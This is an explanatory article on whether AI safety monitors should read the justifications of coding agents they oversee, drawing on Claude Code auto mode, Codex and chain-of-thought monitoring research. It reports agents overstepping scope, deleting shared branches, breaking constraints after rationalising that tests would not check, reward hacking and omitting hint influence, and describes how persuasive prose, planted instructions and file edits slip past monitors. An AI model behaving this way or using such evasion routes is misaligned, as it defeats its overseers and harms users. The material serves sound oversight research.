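# Should an AI monitor read the justifications of the agent it monitors?

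## The agent, the monitor and the agent's account of itself

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can run commands, edit files, query databases and send messages, and it carries out a task by taking many such steps, often with nobody watching. A monitor is another model that reviews those steps and decides whether to allow an action or flag it. Some monitors work live and can stop an action before it happens, while others go through the records afterwards. Much of what either kind reads is the agent's own writing. A coding agent, for example, explains its commands, comments its scripts and tells the user why a step is safe. A justification is any text in which the agent argues that its action is correct, authorised or harmless. Researchers and developers disagree about whether the monitor should see justifications.

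Models do this reviewing mostly because there is too much for people to review. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during testing or training and done harm there. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Anthropic's model Claude read those.

Another difficulty with live review is that people stop paying attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked the user for approval before each risky step, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they read some things and approve others without much attention.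 A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off, and in those sessions the alternative to review by a model is no review. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI developers typically use one frontier agent to monitor another, and the monitor reviews both the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts.

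Writers on the subject call an agent "untrusted" when they do not assume that it means well. The label is a precaution and can apply to an agent that has done nothing wrong. A monitor is "trusted" when its operators assume that it does not seek harm. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, name three things that a monitor needs to catch harmful behaviour: enough capability, freedom from collusion with the agent, and robustness to rationalisation in the text it reads. Trust in this sense covers only freedom from collusion, so a trusted monitor can still be too weak to follow what the agent is doing, or too easily persuaded.

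### One transcript, taken apart

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a piece of software, stored either locally on a programmer's own machine or remotely on a server that the whole team shares. The user may have meant only the local branches, but the agent listed the remote ones, built a search pattern and issued a command to delete the matches.

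Suppose the agent had also written that the user had already approved the deletion. This claim is invented for the example and isn't in the logged incident, though Anthropic gives "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier" as an example of what an agent could write. The transcript would then have six parts.

| Part | In the branch example | What settles its content |
|---|---|---|
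| User request | The instruction to clean up old branches | The user |
| Reasoning text | The agent's working: which branches count as old, and whether the remote ones are included | The agent, freely |
| Message to the user | An announcement that the agent is removing the old branches, as approved | The agent, freely |
| Tool call | The delete command, with the names of the remote branches | The agent picks the command, but the software fixes its effect |
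| Code comment | A note beside the command about the user's approval, which the computer skips | The agent, freely |
| Tool result | The server's list of branches, and later its confirmation that they are gone | The server |

The tool call differs from the agent's other output because it has to work. To delete the branches, an agent must at some point issue a command that deletes them. It can make the command long and hard to read, but the server has to be able to execute it. The comment has no such constraint. A note about the user's approval takes the same few words whether it is true or false, and the command runs just as well without it. The comment is also in-band, meaning that it is part of the same output the monitor has to judge, so a monitor that receives the command also receives the comment unless some software removes it first.

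Real transcripts are messier than the table. Tool calls contain file names, branch names and notes attached to code changes, and the agent often chooses their wording. The agent doesn't write the server's replies, but it decides what to ask, and it can write a file and then read it back, so that its own words return as a tool result. Tool results can also contain text written by strangers, such as the contents of a web page the agent opens. The user request may itself come from another agent. When an agent hands part of its task to a second agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message. Anthropic points out that the task then looks fully authorised to a monitor that sees only the second agent's work.

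Reasoning text and messages to the user are both prose, and either can contain a justification, but they are different kinds of record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates the commands, edits and test results from the agent's reasoning trace, and separates that trace from a short generated explanation, which may not contain the same information. The agent writes the explanation for a reader, whereas it writes the reasoning on the way to a decision. How much the reasoning reveals is disputed.

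### Two kinds of error

A monitor's false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. For example, allowing the deletion of the shared branches is a false negative, and stopping an agent from removing three local branches that the user had listed by name is a false positive.

Making a monitor stricter lowers one of the two error rates but raises the other. In *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, the monitor gives each action a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and the system blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold, by default 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would also block every action that scored 0.4, whether harmful or harmless. To reduce both error rates, the monitor has to get better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

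Anthropic has published error rates for the monitor in Claude Code auto mode, a setting in which a model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The monitor has a fast filter that leans towards blocking, followed by a slower review of the actions the filter flagged. The company measured false positives on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions and false negatives on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The filter alone had a false-positive rate of 8.5% and a false-negative rate of 6.6%. Adding the second stage reduced false positives to 0.4% but raised false negatives to 17%. The rates moved in these directions because the second stage can release actions that the filter flagged but never sees those it passed.

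Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful (an invented proportion). At these rates, the filter alone would stop about 93 harmful actions and about 840 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop 83 harmful actions and about 40 harmless ones. Whether stopping ten more harmful actions is worth interrupting 800 more harmless ones depends on how much damage a missed action would do. A deleted branch that a colleague can restore is a much smaller loss than a leaked password.

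The 17% is also uncertain. It amounts to about nine misses in 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. False negatives are generally hard to measure, because someone has to find the harmful actions by other means before counting how many the monitor missed. AISI had this problem with a monitor it built to spot models cheating in its evaluations. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, estimated the false-negative rate on examples of cheating they had identified by hand, and then treated the monitor's totals as a lower bound.

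### How much a justification should count

When a monitor reads that the user has already approved a deletion, its suspicion may well drop. Whether it ought to drop depends on how often text like this accompanies harmful actions and how often it accompanies harmless ones. The first frequency divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and it tells the monitor how far to move. With J for the presence of a justification:

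$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid J)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid J)}=\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(J\mid\text{harmful})}{P(J\mid\text{harmless})}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of actions are harmful, and that a justification accompanies 90% of the harmful actions and 60% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and 90 of those come with a justification. So do 5,940 of the 9,900 harmless ones. That makes 6,030 actions with a justification, of which 90 are harmful, so a monitor that sees a justification should raise its estimate of the chance of harm from 1% to about 1.5%. If it sees no justification, it should lower the estimate to about 0.25%, since only 10 of the remaining 3,970 actions are harmful.

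If justifications accompanied harmful and harmless actions equally often, seeing one should not change the monitor's estimate of harm. A justification counts in the agent's favour only if it accompanies harmless actions more often than harmful ones. If 30% of harmful actions and 60% of harmless ones came with a justification, seeing one would lower the chance of harm from about 1% to about 0.5%. Fluent or confident wording matters only to the extent that it is more common with one kind of action than the other. These frequencies can also shift. If a monitor is more lenient toward actions that come with a justification, and training rewards agents for getting their actions approved, agents will learn to justify every action, and the presence of a justification will no longer help the monitor tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

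A specific justification can be more useful to a monitor than the mere presence of one, because the monitor can check it. If the agent writes "The user approved this", a monitor that has the user's messages can look for the approval. Finding a message that approves the deletion of these remote branches should greatly lower the monitor's estimate of the chance of harm, because few harmful actions will have an approval like that behind them. In the branch example, the only user message does not mention the shared server, so the claim has no support. A monitor that took the claim on faith would become less suspicious without good reason.

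### Misleading without meaning to

An agent can write a false justification without intending to deceive. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and each could produce the false claim about the branches. An overeager agent understands the request but stretches it, taking "clean up" as permission to clean up the server too. A mistaken agent believes that the branches are its own. Another agent may have read a planted instruction, in a file or on a web page, stating that the approval had been given. Only a misaligned agent, one with a goal of its own, would write the sentence as cover. In all four cases, the monitor sees the same words and the branches are deleted.

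Some of the clearest evidence that an agent's account can look sincere but be wrong comes from four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. During security exercises, Claude models gained access to outsiders' real systems after being wrongly told in their prompts that they had no internet connection. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. When investigators showed other copies of the model the same tool results without the history of the task, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls this pattern biased reasoning, meaning that the model reads the evidence selectively, in ways that favour what it is doing. The company found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the exercise. Whether Mythos 5 believed its own account is less clear,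 because its internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

Milder versions are fairly common. Anthropic searched the training runs of five models and found that in roughly 2% to 4% of episodes, the model recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then broke the constraint. The most common argument was that the tests would not check. Training can make the habit worse. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), researchers trained models towards behaviour that conflicted with their earlier training. The less the models kept to the written principles they were supposed to follow, the more of their reasoning a judge model flagged as motivated. Anthropic and Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, have both reported recent tests showing that innocent-looking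 reasoning can make bad behaviour harder for a monitor to catch.

### Four positions

Some developers would show the monitor only the user's requests and the agent's actions, as Anthropic does in auto mode, so that the agent has no chance to persuade it. Others would let the monitor read the agent's words, especially its reasoning, because OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor with access to the reasoning caught cheating far more effectively than one that saw only actions. A third approach is to keep the words but reduce their influence, by having another model rewrite them or by making the monitor judge the action before it reads the justification. A fourth is to treat a justification as a set of claims that the monitor should check against the record and that a critic, a separate model that examines the agent's answer, should be free to contest.

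## The case for showing the monitor only what the agent did

In behaviour-only monitoring, the monitor sees the agent's actions and none of its prose. The argument for it is that harm comes from the actions, since a command that deletes branches from a shared server deletes them whatever the agent has written about it. A monitor that never sees the agent's reassurances also can't be misled by them.

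This protection does not depend on how capable the monitor is. Let U stand for the user's messages, A for the agent's actions and W for the prose the agent writes around them. If the monitor bases its decision d on U and A alone, then for any two versions of the prose, W and W′,

$$d(U,A,W)=d(U,A,W')$$

and no choice of words can change the outcome. A weak monitor has this property as fully as a strong one. Training a monitor to resist bad arguments gives a weaker assurance, since an agent may produce an argument that the training did not cover.

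An agent's justifications can mislead a monitor even when the agent doesn't intend to deceive it. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, and those statements could have misled a monitor that read them, whether or not the model believed them. Hiding justifications from the monitor also helps in training, because the agent then gains nothing by learning to write persuasive ones.

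However, hiding justifications discards evidence. An ideal reasoner never does worse, on average, with more information, because it can give each piece the weight it deserves. The case for hiding justifications therefore depends on how actual models behave, particularly whether they give the agent's words too much weight.

### What Claude Code's monitor receives

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a monitor of this kind in March 2026, and auto mode has since become the default in Claude Code. The agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because version control lets the user inspect those edits later. Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the monitor.

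For each of these actions, the monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software first removes the agent's messages, the descriptions it attaches to its tool calls, and the tool results. Removing the messages and descriptions guards against the agent persuading the monitor, but Anthropic removes the tool results mainly because they can contain text written by strangers. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to some web address, and the agent might obey it. The monitor never sees the file, but it can still block the action because the user never asked the agent to send passwords anywhere.

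The monitor still reads the user's messages because it needs them to judge whether an action was authorised. A delete command, for example, looks the same whether or not the user asked for it. Anthropic tells the monitor to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The user's messages therefore strongly affect what the monitor allows. In *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, auto mode allowed every call the researchers tried when the user's message contained the instruction for it.

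The product's documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, describes a slightly different input. The monitor no longer receives calls that only look something up, but it does receive a file of standing instructions for the project. This applies to reviews that Claude Code itself requests, but may not apply to the newer reviews that run on Anthropic's servers.

The monitor's fast filter and its slower review read the same input. The filter outputs yes or no as a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces, while the review reasons before it decides. Most actions pass the filter, so the review rarely runs. After a block, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system normally returns the decisions to the user. A false positive therefore usually leads to one retry and does not end the session.

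### Anthropic's comparison of inputs

Anthropic tried other inputs before choosing this one. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the monitor perform worse on the company's test set of overeager actions. A version that received only tool calls, without the user's messages, had the lowest false-negative rate, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. Anthropic does not report the size of these differences.

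The first result is weaker support for hiding justifications than it may seem, because the fuller version added both the agent's messages and the tool results. The agent's arguments, the tool results or the length of the transcript could have caused the drop. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. If length is the main problem, a monitor that handles long transcripts better would benefit much less from the shorter version. Separating the causes would take two more versions of the test, one that adds only the messages and one that adds only the tool results.

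Other research gives some support to both explanations. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* (Arike, Moreno et al., 2026) found that model monitors often perform better with less information about the agent. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that model judges can change their verdict on a web task when the agent's reasoning text changes but its actions do not. Those judges were deciding whether an agent had completed its task, not whether an action was harmful, but the result shows that models can trust an agent's account over the other evidence they have.

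The version that sees only tool calls has a low false-negative rate, probably more because it is strict than because it is good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Without seeing a request, the monitor has no evidence that any action was authorised, so it blocks more actions of both kinds.

### How often the monitor is wrong

Anthropic tested the monitor on employees' tool calls, real overeager actions and synthetic attempts to leak data. Two outside groups have since tested it on harder material. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 routine maintenance requests that deliberately left the permitted targets or the level of risk unclear. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same requests on a newer version of Claude Code. They then added a sentence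 to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch, and had the monitor judge the same actions again. In both studies, a "harmful" action is one outside the permitted scope.

| Test | Number of actions | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real tool calls | 10,000 | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | Not measured |
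| Anthropic: synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues: unclear requests | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues: unclear requests | 24 harmful, 52 harmless | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues: scope stated | The same 76 | 8% | 2% |

The synthetic leaks were probably easier to catch than the overeager actions because sending secrets to an outside address breaks a rule whatever the user asked for, while an overeager action usually resembles what the user requested. The unclear requests are even harder, and Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and Anthropic's to the different workload.

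On these requests, the monitor in Yang and colleagues' test could barely tell out-of-scope actions from authorised ones. It blocked 46% of the first kind and 37% of the second, a difference small enough to be chance. The sample was also small and the monitor inconsistent. It missed 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions the first time, then 10 and 16 in two repeats with the same actions.

But these errors arose mainly because rules were left unstated, not because the agent's prose was hidden. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions by the three coding agents that Yang and colleagues tested, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. For example, a user asked for old files to be deleted but did not say that the agent could delete only the user's own files. The agent had no way of knowing this rule, so an honest explanation could not have supplied it. When the researchers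 stated the scope and reran the tasks from the start, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

Ji and colleagues also found a gap unrelated to what the monitor reads. Of the 253 actions in their test that changed something, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. With those edits included, 81% of the out-of-scope actions went through.

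Anthropic has also published newer figures, from a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor in response, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but failed to catch about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic credits the improvement mainly to giving the monitor more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. This fits well with the principle that a monitor should get its facts from software and not from the agent, but it is evidence against the broader claim that a monitor always does better with less to read.

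In real use from May to June 2026, 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval. A separate study with 1,053 paid testers also favours auto mode. In the real-use data, however, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

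### What the monitor cannot see

One drawback of this design is that the monitor cannot tell where the agent got the values it uses. If a user writes "cancel my job", the agent may search a shared computing cluster, find a job called abc123 and cancel it. The monitor sees the cancellation but not the search results, so it cannot tell whether abc123 is the user's job, a colleague's job or a name the agent made up. Anthropic accepts this drawback because the design protects against planted instructions.

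Yang and colleagues tested how much tool results matter to a monitor. They had nine models judge recorded actions in a format based on the monitor in Qwen Code, a coding agent. That monitor reads user messages and tool calls but not tool results. When told what the agent was permitted to do, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, and adding the tool results cut this to 4%. When the models were not told, adding the results did not help overall, and the miss rate across all tasks went from 58% to 62%. A tool result can show that a job belongs to a colleague, but this helps only if the monitor also knows that colleagues' jobs are off limits.

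This problem comes from removing tool results, and a developer could keep those while still removing the agent's prose. Anthropic has restored some of the missing information. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks for such work itself and passes the result to the monitor. The monitor blocks a command by default if it still cannot identify the target, as when the command deletes whatever folder a variable points to and nothing in the visible conversation sets that variable. In other cases the user has to supply the missing information. According to Anthropic, the monitor does not receive command output showing that a repository is public, but it does receive a message in which the user says so.

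A monitor that sees only actions also misses the agent's stated purpose. From the command alone, it can't tell whether an agent stopped a program that had frozen or one that somebody needed. In *Gaming the Judge*, removing the agents' original reasoning reduced the share of real successes that several judges recognised by up to 13 percentage points, which suggests that honest reasoning helps a model interpret actions. Anthropic notes that reasoning may also reveal a bad intent behind a harmless-looking action, which only a monitor that reads the reasoning would catch. The company regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary.

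Removing the agent's messages can make the user's messages harder to understand. In the design Anthropic describes, if the agent asks in an ordinary message whether it should delete twelve remote branches and the user answers "yes", the monitor sees the "yes" but not the question.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly decided that something the user had said permitted it. When one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, the monitor took this to permit a force push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Hiding the agent's prose does not prevent these errors, because the monitor based its justifications on the user's words and the agent had not argued for them. Anthropic also tried rewording the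 monitor's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

According to the documentation, users now have to be specific. Telling the agent "you can force-push" does not lift the block, because the message must also name the branch. A restriction such as "wait until I review before deploying" stays in force until the user lifts it, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. These rules make consent easier to check, but they require more effort from the user and block more actions when the user is vague.

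### Commands are made of words too

A monitor that judges "what the agent did" usually judges a piece of text, which may not show what the action's effect will be. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the command "make clean", which runs whatever steps a project has listed under the name "clean". Those steps might delete temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another. Auto mode's monitor can examine a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, because writing it was a tool call. If the script was already in the project, its contents would appear only in a tool result, which the monitor doesn't see, so it has little besides the name to judge by.

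Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run an ordinary-looking tool that secretly destroys files, each paired with a version in which the tool is harmless. With auto mode in place, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers then replaced auto mode's monitor with a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, reports the changes to a model, and undoes them if the model rejects them. The share ending in harm fell to 6.9%. Both monitors ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the difference comes from the method, though auto mode might have done better with the Anthropic model it normally uses.

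Outside Claude Code, a monitor that saw only the command and its observed effects did better still: 1% of dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked no harmless twins. Also showing it the user's request and the rest of the dialogue raised the harm rate to 7.8%. This is strong evidence for judging actions by their effects, at least when those effects are bad under almost any request, such as destroying source code. Judging by effects would help less with the old branches, where the effect is clear but the user's intent is uncertain. The isolated copy also has no network connection, so it would record the attempt to reach the server but not the deletion.

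Names also influence auto mode's decisions in other ways. By default, the monitor treats any machine with "prod" in its name as sensitive, since the word usually marks a live system, and treats a repository as private unless its name or host suggests otherwise. If an agent names a function "remove_stale_copies", a monitor that reads the code also reads the claim that the copies are stale. Anthropic's list of what it removes does not include comments inside a script. Software could delete comments without changing what the script does, but a program needs names of some kind to run.

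Sometimes an agent acts by writing prose. Agents write commit messages, post comments on other people's code, and hand tasks to other agents in ordinary sentences. A comment can start a deployment if an automated system is set up to respond to it. Anthropic has the monitor review the task description before a second agent starts work, the messages between agents, and the second agent's final report. The monitor has to read these texts to judge them, and any of them can contain a justification.

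## The case for letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning

A monitor that sees only actions has to treat identical commands alike. If two agents issue the same command to delete twelve remote branches, one after confirming that the branches are abandoned and the other without checking, the monitor has to allow both or block both. The agents differ in what they knew and what they were trying to do, which they are most likely to have written down in their reasoning text.

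In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) proposed having monitors search models' reasoning for an intent to misbehave, which is possible because current models reason in human language. They expected the method to miss some misbehaviour and warned that developers' later decisions could weaken it.

The monitor can treat the agent's reasoning as evidence about the agent without accepting its conclusions, much as an auditor reads a company's internal emails.

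A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can also sometimes intervene before the agent proposes a harmful action. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), agents came across planted instructions while they worked, and monitors tried to predict from part of the reasoning whether the agents would obey. In one setting, the stronger monitors predicted this fairly well after 256 tokens of reasoning, out of a typical 834. In another, they needed 1,024 out of a typical 1,432.

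### Reasoning text compared with explanations

The argument is much stronger for reasoning text than for messages and comments that explain the agent's actions, because the agent may need the reasoning to reach its decision. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that a model has to write out its steps to succeed at a sufficiently hard task. If a harmful action requires that much reasoning, a monitor will be able to read those steps. On an easy task, the model may settle on its answer first and then write reasoning to rationalise it.

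This limits the argument. Deleting old branches takes little thought, so an agent could overstep in that way without writing anything revealing. Reasoning text should be most informative about harm that needs planning, and less so about the small oversteps that make up much of Anthropic's test data.

Training is another reason to expect a model's reasoning to differ from what it writes for readers. Developers usually reward the final output, and users read the model's messages, so both put more pressure on that text than on the reasoning, provided that developers leave the reasoning out of the reward. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) suggests that models trained this way may learn to leave suspicious material out of their answers while keeping it in their reasoning, where it is useful. If so, the omission is a by-product of training rather than deliberate deception.

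Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, each with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong option that the hint pointed to. Young then searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint. Only the reasoning contained such words in 55.4% of the cases, both did in 32.4%, only the answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. A monitor that read only the answers would have found a mention of the hint in about a third of the cases, compared with 88% for a monitor that read the reasoning.

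The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint varied widely by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in any of its 819 answers. Across models, answers fairly often disclosed that the model had followed a professor, but rarely that it had stuck to an earlier response.

These percentages are approximate. The keywords included common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear by chance in reasoning thousands of tokens long. A keyword search also misses paraphrases. Some models might have picked the wrong option even without the hint, so they had no influence to acknowledge. But these problems are unlikely to explain why the omissions are almost all in one direction.

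### What an ideal monitor could learn

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out when reasoning text can help a monitor at all. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output, and Y the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether the output is harmful. The central quantity is the conditional mutual information between reasoning and output, given the prompt:

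$$I(O;Z\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(O\mid X,Z)}{P(O\mid X)}\right]$$

The mutual information between the reasoning and the output, given the prompt, measures how much the reasoning improves the prediction of the output on average. If it is zero, the reasoning doesn't change the probability of any output, including a harmful one, so it can't help a monitor that already has the prompt predict harm. This kind of monitoring therefore requires some mutual information to succeed.

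It is not sufficient, because the information may concern something other than harm. The quantity splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{I(Y;Z\mid X)}_{\text{about the property}}+\underbrace{I(O;Z\mid X,Y)}_{\text{about the rest}}=I(O;Z\mid X)$$

The first part is information about the property that the monitor cares about, and the second is information about everything else in the output. For example, reasoning that settles the names of a program's variables, but gives no sign of whether the program cheats, contributes only to the second part. If δ is the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt, then

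$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

Reading the agent's reasoning never makes an ideal monitor worse, because the monitor can ignore text that does not help. The benefit is limited by how much information the reasoning contains about harm, so reasoning with little such information cannot help much, however good the monitor is.

In this model the monitor does not see the output, whereas the monitors in coding products see the proposed command. Anwar and colleagues assume that harm depends only on the prompt and the output. Under that assumption, an ideal monitor that had seen both would gain nothing from the reasoning. Reasoning can help a monitor that sees the command only if the harm depends on facts that the request and the command do not show, such as who owns the branches, or if the monitor is not capable enough to work out what the command will do.

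An agent's reasoning can help a monitor of limited ability even where it would add nothing for an ideal one. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) deals with such limited readers and gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In the classical sense, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, but a reader who can't decrypt them can't use it. Decryption adds no information in that sense, but it makes the information usable. Similarly, the text of a long script may determine what the script does, while a weak monitor learns more from a sentence of reasoning about its purpose.

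### The same reasoning with two monitors

A limited monitor can also misuse the reasoning. In a hypothetical batch of 100 borderline deletions, the requests and commands look the same, but 60 deletions are harmful and 40 are harmless. The agents' reasoning falls into three groups.

| What the reasoning contains | Harmful deletions | Harmless deletions |
|---|---|---|
| A remark that some branches may belong to colleagues | 18 | 4 |
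| A statement that the user has approved the deletion | 36 | 12 |
| A check that each branch is merged and unused | 6 | 24 |

If both kinds of error count equally, the best policy without the reasoning is to block all 100 deletions, which is right 60 times. An ideal monitor that reads the reasoning would block the first two groups and allow the third, and it would be right 78 times (18 + 36 + 24). It would block the deletions that come with a statement of approval because that statement accompanies 60% of harmful deletions and only 30% of harmless ones.

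Suppose a second monitor believes every statement of approval. It blocks the first group and allows the other two, so it is right 54 times (18 + 12 + 24), six fewer than it would be without the reasoning. Both monitors read the same text. On average, that text removes about 0.21 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether a deletion is harmful, but the second monitor draws the wrong conclusion from part of it.

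A developer could guard against this by letting the reasoning raise the monitor's suspicion but never lower it. But in this batch, the monitor would then go back to blocking everything, because the whole gain came from the deletions it could allow after reading the agent's checks.

Anwar and colleagues divide the shortfall of real monitors into two errors. The information gap arises when a monitor misjudges which output will follow from the reasoning, and elicitation error arises when it misjudges whether that output has the property in question. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, and give monitors distracted by misleading rationalisations as an example. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found this pattern in judges of factual answers. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers because the accompanying reasoning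 was fluent. Strong judges were more selective, but polished, misleading reasoning still fooled some of them.

### How much monitors gain in practice

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reports the best-known measurement, though the models it used have since been superseded. During training on coding tasks, one of OpenAI's frontier models had found two shortcuts that let it pass the tests without doing the work. GPT-4o, used as the monitor, caught 60% of the cases when given only the tool calls and final outputs, and 95% when also given the reasoning. Most of the improvement came from one of the shortcuts, where the catch rate rose from 40% to 93%. The share of flags that pointed to either shortcut fell slightly, from 81% to 77%, although some of the other flags may have correctly identified other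 kinds of cheating.

The agent often stated in its reasoning that it meant to get around the task, which made its cheating easier for the monitor to detect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* accepts that reading the reasoning gave the monitor an advantage but limits the result to the models, tasks and forms of cheating that Baker and colleagues tested. It adds that a suspicious action remains suspicious even when the reasoning contains nothing incriminating, because the reasoning may be incomplete or misleading.

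Research from 2026 suggests that the gain from reading an agent's reasoning depends heavily on how capable the monitor is. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* compared monitors with an estimate of how well anyone could predict the agent's choice at a given point. Two weaker monitors fell significantly short of that estimate in all 15 comparisons, while three stronger ones did in only 3 of 18. The weaker monitors mostly misread evidence that was present in the reasoning. The stronger monitors often lacked evidence when they missed an agent that was already bound to obey a planted instruction. In 9 of 15 such early misses, the reasoning had not yet mentioned the instruction.

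Stronger monitors still make many mistakes on hard material. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, to check 237 solutions to difficult physics questions for errors. The models' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching faulty solutions and passing sound ones, averaged 0.637, where guessing would score 0.5. It rose to 0.796 when the models also received the correct answer, but the improvement came from solutions whose answers were wrong. There was no evidence that having the correct answer helped with the 24 solutions that reached it through faulty reasoning. Those 24 are the most similar to acceptable work that an agent produced by cheating.

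The researchers then gave the monitors false answers labelled as correct. When a false answer matched a faulty solution's conclusion, the share of such solutions that the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. The monitors were mostly comparing the conclusion with the label, not checking the argument. A test that supplies the correct answer can therefore make a reasoning monitor look better than it will be in use, where no such answer exists. The models wrote the solutions as numbered steps on request, so they resemble explanations more than raw reasoning text, but a long technical argument is about as hard to follow in either form.

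A better monitor helps only if the reasoning contains evidence it can use. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models on flawed rewards until they cheated on at least 59% of coding tasks and at least 93% of two other kinds of task. Replacing a weak monitor with a much newer one raised two monitorability scores, which run from 0 to 1, by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. On coding tasks, the newer monitor did better when the reasoning included a draft of the solution that it could check. When the reasoning had shrunk to short, uninformative phrases, it gave the monitor little evidence.

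Reasoning can also be easy to read but leave out what matters. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, in a setup where it could earn the reward by producing empty translations. Its reasoning scored 4 out of 4 for legibility but less than 1 out of 4 for coverage, which measures how much of the reasoning behind an output appears in the text. The monitor's accuracy fell sharply during training, even though the model was not rewarded for fooling it. This matters most when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The proposal is meant for those cases, and Brodsky reports that monitoring can fail in them.

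### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a monitor that sees some of the agent's prose but not all of it. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It has to ask permission to go outside the sandbox. In Auto-review mode, introduced in April 2026, the monitor is a second Codex agent that answers these requests in place of the user.

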